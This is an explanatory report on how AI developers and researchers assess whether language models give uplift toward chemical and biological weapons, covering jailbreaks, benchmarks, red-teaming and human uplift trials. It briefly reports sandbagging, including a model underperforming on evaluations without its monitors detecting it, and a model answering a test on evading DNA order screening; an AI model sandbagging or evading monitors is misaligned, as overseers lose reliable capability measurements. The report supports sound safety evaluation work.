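# Weapons-relevant help from AI models: how the risk is assessed and how jailbreaks affect it

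## What is dual-use risk, and what does a jailbreak change?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Widely used models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT were trained on scientific papers and textbooks, among other text, and they can explain a laboratory protocol or suggest why an experiment failed. Nearly everyone who asks for such help is a student, a scientist or an engineer, but a few people may want to build a weapon. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them, and other people look for ways past those safeguards. Experts disagree about how much danger this adds, partly because researchers can't test for it directly and have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

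Knowledge and tools are *dual use* when they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, a problem older than AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses the World Health Organisation's description of such work: "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". For example, a vaccine researcher asks which parts of a flu virus the human immune system recognises in order to decide what the vaccine should contain. Someone who hoped for a virus that existing immunity would miss might start from the same question. Both would find the answer in the same textbook chapter, and the wording of the question wouldn't show which of them was asking.

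An answer that general does no harm, and refusing it would be silly, but deciding what to answer gets harder as the questions become more practical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, sorts biological requests by how much they would let someone do. General explanations count as low-risk dual use. Detailed help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent counts as high-risk dual use, even though vaccine and drug developers need the same help. Only a narrow set of requests, such as those for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, has hardly any legitimate use. To withhold the dangerous material, an AI developer therefore has to withhold some useful material too, or find out who is asking.

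Chemistry has the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity instead of therapeutic benefit. Within six hours, it had produced designs for 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. The researchers only had to change what the model optimised for, though making any of the molecules would have been a separate job.

### Uplift, and compared with what?

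The relevant measure of risk is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, including the internet, textbooks, colleagues and other available AI models. A model can therefore contain dangerous information without making anyone more dangerous.

A study of whether chatbots help people plan attacks can mislead if it has no comparison group using only the internet. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Its organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had not checked how far the students would have got with a search engine. When the research organisation RAND ran a comparable exercise with an internet-only group, it found no statistically significant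 difference between the groups. Those models are now several generations old, and later trials have had different results, so the lasting lesson is that these studies need a comparison group.

A model can give uplift even if everything it says is already public, because public facts can be hard to find, trust or apply. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Similarly, an October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that AI systems can present protocols already online in more detailed, tailored or accessible form. It also called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested.

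*Marginal risk* extends the comparison from one person to the world. It is the risk a model adds to what would exist if its developer had not released it. A claim of low marginal risk means little unless the reader knows what the model is being compared with. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measures harm against a world in which attackers have only the sorts of tools available in 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "marginal" for the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and also gives an "absolute" figure for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A new model could therefore seem to add a lot of risk compared with the 2023 baseline but little compared with its competitors. If every company reports only the comparison with its competitors, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while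 the total risk rises.

### The same answer, three different people

The value of an answer also depends on who receives it. Consider a correct, detailed explanation of why a certain laboratory procedure keeps failing.

A *novice*, someone with little or no training in the field, has the most to gain from the explanation in principle, because the model stands in for years of teaching. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that long training and restricted access to pathogens have kept the pool of capable people small, and that public AI systems now threaten to widen it. But a novice may lack the hands-on skill to act on the explanation, and cannot tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. For OpenAI's system card, seven specialists tried a version of ChatGPT agent without its refusals. They thought its mistakes could still set semi-experienced users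 back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. They expected the largest gains among graduate students and researchers from other disciplines, who already have laboratory experience and judgement, though they also worried about novices who were resourceful and persistent.

A *trained expert* already knows much of what a model could explain. A model offers this person speed, and competence in neighbouring specialities that a project needs but one career rarely covers. Experts are far fewer than novices (Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the relevant skills and access to materials), but each starts much closer to success. In OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent, the formal threshold concerns novices who acquire or create known biological threats, and OpenAI added a pathway for experts after outside specialists raised it.

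A *state-backed team* can employ the experts and build the laboratory. For a known weapon, a model's explanation would save it perhaps a few hours of work. The uplift would be large only if the model contributed something the team's own scientists could not, such as a workable new design. Anthropic treats novel weapons as a separate threat, focusing on moderately resourced groups with expert support. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give already well-resourced actors that kind of uplift. States probably also need jailbreaks the least, since they may be able to steal a model or train their own.

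Most attention has gone to novices because there are so many of them. If a model raised even a small fraction of untrained people to the level of experts, the number of people able to attempt an attack could grow by a large factor, whereas the number of states would stay about the same.

### Four conditions for harm

Biosecurity researchers describe an attack as a chain of steps, where failure at any step ends the attempt. In the version Peppin and colleagues use, an actor forms a malicious intention, turns it into a biological idea and then into data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and disperses it. For AI models, the chain reduces to four conditions: someone has the intent, a model has the capability, that person can access that capability, and they complete the material and laboratory steps, which text cannot perform for them.

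A rough formula makes the relation between these conditions easier to see. Let N be the number of people who make a serious attempt, and a the share of them who obtain the model's full help. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and p₁ the chance with it. Then

expected extra attacks ≈ N × a × (p₁ − p₀)

Intent determines *N*. A more capable model widens the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀, but the material and laboratory steps limit how wide it can get. Safeguards affect *a*.

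A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. It raises *a* but leaves the other terms unchanged, since it doesn't add to what the model knows or supply equipment or skill. As an invented example, suppose 100 people make an attempt, safeguards stop all but 5% of them from getting help, and one unaided attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If help from a weak model raises the chance of success to two in 10,000, the model adds 0.0005 expected attacks with safeguards and 0.01 with a jailbreak that lets everyone through. If help from a strong model raises the chance to one in 100, the model adds about 0.05 expected attacks with safeguards and about 1 with the jailbreak. The jailbreak multiplies the added risk by twenty in both cases, but the risk added by the weak model is still close to zero. News that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore of little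 use for judging the risk without knowing what the model can do.

The formula oversimplifies in several ways. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, so the user doesn't get its full capability. Intent may depend on the other terms, because some people might try only once success looks feasible. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models partly to avoid encouraging attempts. Access is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, according to the specialists it consulted, most of the ways a model could contribute involve long processes and repeated interactions. Anthropic's safeguards report describes this as dozens of queries over weeks or months. A jailbreak that extracts one answer therefore gives an attacker little help. A *universal jailbreak*, which works across most harmful requests in a field, is more worrying,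 and Anthropic built its defences mainly against those. It did not set out to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

Anthropic acknowledges a gap in that reasoning. Someone might get a good plan in one short session and spend the following months carrying it out without a model. The company thinks sustained advice is far more likely to matter and provisionally left the short-session case out of its main analysis, though it admits it has no confident view of how likely that case is.

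Sceptics have concentrated on the condition about materials and laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues argued in December 2024 that access to information is only an early stage, that equipment, materials and wet-laboratory skill remain formidable barriers, and that nobody had shown a link between better information and success at later stages. Much of that skill, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has gone far enough, is *tacit knowledge*, which is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. If the need for it is as large an obstacle as they suppose, p₁ stays close to p₀ however good the model's answers become.

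Two replies have some force. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) accepts that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials is a barrier, but says such barriers are "not absolute". Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easily bought equipment have made materials less of a bottleneck, so know-how is now a larger share of the obstacle. Neither reply shows that a novice could succeed, but both suggest that the obstacle is not fixed and that a model good at troubleshooting might reduce it. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed disagreement over tacit knowledge among the main reasons it could not translate test scores into risk.

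### Why biology comes first

The argument so far applies to any weapon, but developers' safeguards concentrate heavily on biology. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are usually abbreviated as CBRN (CBRNE adds explosives). These weapons differ in how far the harm from one success can spread and in how much of the difficulty is a matter of knowledge.

Biological agents with pandemic potential score badly on both. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so the damage isn't proportional to the attacker's resources. For scale, Anthropic cites estimates of the output lost to COVID-19 that range from $8.5 trillion over two years to $28 trillion over six. Some biological weapons, such as the anthrax in the letters posted in the United States in 2001, do not spread from person to person, and an attack of that kind stays roughly as large as the attacker makes it. Anthropic also regards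 knowledge and skill as the bottleneck in biology, and a language model could reduce that obstacle. Terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare, with limited casualties, so the priority given to these agents rests much more on how bad a successful attack could be than on how often anyone has come near one.

Chemical weapons also depend on knowledge, but the harm is limited to the area the chemical reaches. Anthropic believes that causing catastrophic harm with them would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. OpenAI likewise puts biological tests first and uses them as the indicator for its combined biological and chemical category.

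For radiological and nuclear weapons, the main constraint is obtaining the material. Even an excellent explanation of weapon physics doesn't provide fissile material, so Anthropic narrowed the analysis in its *Risk Report* from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons. It continues to work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk.

Explosives are not among the report's four categories of catastrophic risk. They would rank low by the same two tests, because the damage is local and instructions were circulating long before language models existed. But that ranking considers only the worst case, and bombings are far more common than biological attacks. A safeguard designed around pandemics may do little to prevent bombings.

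### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Until 2025, most of this debate was about future models. It became practical that May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combine filters designed to resist universal jailbreaks with tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model able to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. Before the evaluations were complete, the company had already decided to apply the protections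 so that it could practice using them before they became necessary. It reserved the right to relax them if the model proved to be below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm, and activated the matching safeguards. The system card states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The company reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could take a model past it even if each one looked too minor to raise concern. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, described the decision to act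 without definitive evidence as a best practice for other developers.

Both companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof. They now required safeguards unless they could show that the danger was absent, rather than waiting for evidence that it was present. The argument for this is that the first evidence might be an attack. The drawback is that what a company can rule out depends on how good its tests are. If the tests are imprecise, the company can't rule out danger for almost any capable model, and the safeguards block requests from legitimate biologists.

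The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI used nearly identical wording when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. Anthropic came to require ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. In February 2026, it still said it had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors pose.

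## How is a model's weapons-relevant knowledge measured?

Testers measure a model's knowledge with exam questions about laboratory work, longer planning tasks, and conversations in which specialists try to draw out as much of that knowledge as they can. None of these methods requires trial participants, so a developer can repeat most of them for each new model. They measure only capability, one of the four conditions for harm, and don't show whether a person could act on the model's knowledge.

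### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A random selection is right one time in sixteen on a four-statement question, and less often on longer ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in the table Anthropic published in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 55.8%.

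These scores suggest that, given a good written description of a problem, the better models reach a fully correct diagnosis more often than most specialists. They don't show that a model has twice a virologist's knowledge of the field, because an expert who judges nine statements correctly and misses the tenth gets no credit. The test also doesn't measure the ability to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, or carry out the fix.

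LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more ordinary biology. Anthropic uses four of the benchmark's task sets: reading figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Anyone can check scores on a public test, but its questions can end up in training data, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers.

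Multiple-choice questions also show the model the right answer among the wrong ones. OpenAI rewrote 108 LAB-Bench protocol questions so that the model has to supply the answer itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, below the 80th percentile score of 54% among 19 scientists with doctorates. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had already beaten the human baseline on the original multiple-choice protocol questions. The two companies tested different models and may have set their human baselines differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question format, but it is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results.

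OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice. The expert bar is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores on every test except the tacit-knowledge one. On that test, it is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is counted as the group's answer.

| Test | Questions | Expert bar | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
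| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tests in the bottom two rows are meant to measure knowledge that is hard to find in print. OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge set with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the questions should be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people in the field. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used and added realistic mistakes. Still, a model that can identify the mistake in an expert's written account may be much less useful to someone who cannot describe what went wrong.

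Refusals complicate all of these scores. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two percentages imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, declined or only partly answered 16, and got six wrong. The model scores well below the expert bar if those 16 count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a conservative upper bound, because a jailbroken model might not refuse. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions and scored a pre-release version at 57.8% on the virology test. Comparing two companies' scores therefore means little without knowing how each treated refusals.

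### Longer tasks and expert red teams

A project requires many steps in the right order, and an exam question tests only one of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has asked models to write complete protocols for dual-use biology procedures, a job that takes a human expert several hours. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AI graders marked each protocol from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. The institute checked the marks by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

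The institute also wrote open-ended questions about common laboratory problems. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model the institute tested did. The best systems' scores were almost 90% higher than the experts', which means a little over 80% on the biology questions. Models took longer to improve at giving advice based on photographs. Until mid-2025 their advice was worse than what a novice could get from a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory, but then models passed the experts on this task too.

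Models did worse when they had to combine steps. In a test of designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, they could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because AI systems grade much of this work, and the UK AI Security Institute says validating those graders remains a significant focus.

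Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, cover the process of acquiring a pathogen, from workflow design to laboratory protocols. The model is scored on its best of five attempts. This is a sensible way to measure the limit of what it can do, but a novice with five different plans would not know which one to trust.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge its answers themselves instead of using an answer key. For Claude Opus 4, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days in extended conversations with both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training. They found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would still stop many actors from succeeding. Unlike a fixed test, a specialist can follow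 up on a vague answer and notice a subtle error. But a specialist also knows what to ask, so the exercise may overstate how much help a beginner would get. There is also no human baseline, and another team might have reached a different conclusion.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tried to combine the breadth of an exam with expert marking. They objected that existing tests mostly check whether an answer is right, when the question is whether it improves on ordinary sources. They also thought that such tests neglect differences between attackers and leave out the parts of an attack that are not biology, such as covert operations. Their own set has 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. Fifteen specialists rated one model's replies for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a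 user would be to accept them. This tells a developer where a model helps most, but each specialist had between roughly 200 and 400 replies to mark, which is a lot of work to repeat for every release. (The reviewers had to discard a few replies in which the model had mistaken a bacterium for a vegetable.)

Most of these tests examine a language model alone, although models can now operate specialised biological software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that testing models and software separately can miss what they can do together, including an agent's ability to rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. SecureBio has begun to measure a similar ability. Across six tasks, a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reproduced biological AI models from the literature at 83% of their published performance, up from 69% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6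 Sol.

### How Anthropic's table fits together

A table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 compares two models on several kinds of evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 has ASL-3 protections, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the most capable model that Anthropic kept under its lighter ASL-2 protections. On the two long-form virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 and 0.912, above Anthropic's 0.8 threshold for the stronger protections, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.76 and 0.635, below it. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench task sets, and Sonnet 4 beat it on none.

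Anthropic reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test only to show the trend. The scores are 48.3% and 39.7%, both far above the virologists' 22.1%. Anthropic believes its ASL-2 models contribute little catastrophic risk even though they beat experts on this test, so beating experts does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

The columns also include results from models other than the ones named. Anthropic used another model's result when that model had scored higher or when the named model had not been given the test. The 0.89 is from Sonnet 4.5, the 0.76 from Haiku 4.5 and the 0.397 from Sonnet 3.7. The red team's conclusion in the Opus 4.6 column is about Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. The table is best read as a ceiling for each level of protection rather than a profile of two models.

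The table's remaining row comes from a trial with human participants and also dates from Opus 4. Anthropic now runs such trials only on models below the frontier, where the result could change which protections a model gets. This is a reasonable use of a testing budget if the only question is which safeguards to apply, but it means that how much the most capable models could help a novice is largely unmeasured.

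### Ruling danger out

This way of working makes sense if the tests are *rule-out* tests, a term Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* uses for a group of evaluations. A rule-out test measures something an attacker would need from the model. If the model cannot do it, the model is probably safe in that respect. If it can, there is one less reason for reassurance, but the attacker may still face many other obstacles. A *rule-in* test would have to show that the model makes a dangerous project more likely to succeed. No exam can show that, and a trial with people is the closest substitute.

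Invented numbers can illustrate this asymmetry. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice, and that any such model would pass their test 95% of the time. If harmless models pass only 10% of the time, a fail cuts the chance of danger to under 1%, while a pass raises it to about 50%, which is a good reason for precautions but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If models improve and harmless ones pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

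A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might raise them. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it.

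A test must also measure an ability that an attacker needs. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that tacit knowledge is such an ability. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. If they are right, a model could fail a test of tacit knowledge and still be dangerous. A single case from chemistry is weak evidence about biology, which requires different skills, but it does count against treating hands-on skill as an absolute barrier.

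### When every model passes

A test is *saturated* when models score so well on it that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. By September 2026, much of the evidence about novices came from saturated tests. GPT-6 Astra scored above the expert bar on three of OpenAI's four tests when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three because they might be saturated. OpenAI again treated the model as High capability as a precaution.

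Attention has therefore moved to the harder question of whether a model could help experts create something new. OpenAI now has four tests of this kind, three of them introduced with Astra, in which the model makes predictions about real biological data. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will package themselves, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In another, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, and Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Astra also fell short on the other two, so OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the company's Critical level. These tests can still be used to rule out that level, and scores on them have plenty of room to rise. However, the thresholds are rough. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for the three new tests it relied on internal discussion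 and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many concrete evaluations and that the company now relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, also covers Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as no riskier than Mythos 5, and in September it concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was also below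 CB-2.

While models were failing the tests, a company could base its decision on their scores. Once models pass, it needs other evidence. It can write a harder test, run a slow and expensive trial, or ask a few specialists for their opinion, which is the quickest option.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is little evidence about chemical weapons. Anthropic says its February table summarizes chemical and biological capability, but the rows are about biology. OpenAI judges its combined chemical and biological category by biological tests, so it could miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. The UK AI Security Institute does test chemistry, using more than 280 questions on which experts scored 48%. In 2025 it said that models' performance in chemistry was quickly catching up with their performance in biology. The questions cover general laboratory science, so the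 results show that models are good at chemistry but not how much they would help with a weapon.

Even less has been published about models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's February report leaves them out, and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra covered only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This is partly because US law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons. Most company staff could not lawfully write realistic questions or hold the answer key, although anyone can write an exam on reactor physics. Government specialists can do both, but they cannot publish the questions without showing which details matter. Even a score might confirm that something the model said was correct, so outsiders may learn that a test took place but can't check it.

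### Who sets the exam, and who marks it

A developer that hopes to release a model usually also chooses the tests, decides what score would be worrying, and publishes the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* shows how much this can matter when automated tests can't settle the question. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2, but object that the conclusion rests mostly on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspect that one automated test, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, but disclosed no such outside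 testing for chemical and biological risks.

Developers have responded by bringing outsiders into parts of the process. SecureBio wrote the virology test and helped write Anthropic's long-form tasks, and academic and commercial laboratories supplied unpublished data for OpenAI's newer ones. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra before release and published findings that included some uncomfortable ones. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, the model produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both criteria, though expert reviewers questioned how practical it was.

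OpenAI has also been fairly open about faults in its own tests. It retired one on protein binding after finding that some interim versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a computer setting. OpenAI replaced tests in the same document that clears Astra, but Astra did not need the change to be cleared, because it was far below the threshold on both of the tests that were dropped. Outside partners can improve the questions and make the marking more credible, but the company still decides where to set the threshold and how much of the evidence to publish.

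## Does access to a model help people do the work?

Measuring uplift requires a trial with people. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. The trials published so far all concern biology, and their results differ. In trials using much the same models from 2025, novices with a model did about four times better than an internet-only group on biology problems at a computer, but no better at finishing a sequence of laboratory tasks.

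RAND's early exercise found no statistically significant gain, and neither did a trial that OpenAI published in 2024. Both now matter mainly as history.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of these, 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the group had some knowledge of biology despite having little lab experience.

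Each participant worked alone and could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Staff provided goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more striking one afterwards.

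Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without (6.6%). This difference doesn't show that models made people worse, since two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

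The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and a trial of this size could have detected a gap that wide. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The results for single tasks are somewhat more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance created by randomisation. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the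 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model, which uses the results on each task to sharpen the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with roughly an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the interval's upper end makes a fivefold or tenfold gain per task look very unlikely for people like these using the models of mid-2025.

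The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous piece of work, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or carry on after eight weeks. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

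The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were available. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but still expected models to double the success rate. After learning the outcome, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered how likely a large human-caused disease outbreak was in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

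### Biology problems at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found a much larger effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding tasks under only one of these conditions. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

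The 4.16 figure is probably not a plain average of the ratios between scores, because Zhang and colleagues also give "approximately 4×" as the most extreme gain on any single set of problems. It may be a ratio of odds, which comes out larger. For example, if accuracy rises from 10% to 30%, the score triples but the odds rise almost fourfold. Either way the effect is large, since even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

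Four of the problem sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give novices ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On those problems, participants would have done better by pasting in the question and copying the answer. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from the model's own ability to answer the questions, with some accuracy lost when novices passed on its answers. This still matters for risk, because someone who needs the answer to a hard biology question can get it. But it is weaker evidence of whether the person understood the answer or could have used it.

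When asked about safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work. This figure doesn't measure how well safeguards stop someone who is asking for a weapon. Participants were reporting their own impressions, and a well-aimed safeguard should allow some of the questions because they avoid overtly hazardous material, as the virology test does by design. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which became available halfway through the study.

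The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two public tests online. The researchers couldn't rule out that some people in the internet-only condition used a model outside the study, which would have made the measured gap too small.

### Plans on paper

In some trials, people plan an attack without carrying any of it out. Anthropic gave participants two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. People who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, or 2.53 times as high. Those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the internet-only score. Opus 4 fell just short of the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stronger protections,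 but the company applied them anyway.

Every plan from the Opus 4 group contained critical failures. A grader can give marks for the sound parts of a plan, but an attack fails if any essential step fails. So a score of 63% doesn't imply a 63% chance of success, nor does a score 2.53 times as high imply 2.53 times the danger.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends heavily on the control group's score. No plan can score above 100%, so a control score of 25% limits the ratio to 100 ÷ 25 = 4. At that control score, a ratio of 2.8 requires a score of 70%, which is seven points above the Opus 4 group's 63% and well within the stated uncertainty. If the control group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15 and crossed the threshold. With a control score of 40%, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.5, so no model could have crossed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues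 say earlier uplift studies had around eight to ten participants, and in groups that small, one or two unusually good or bad plans could move the average by several points.

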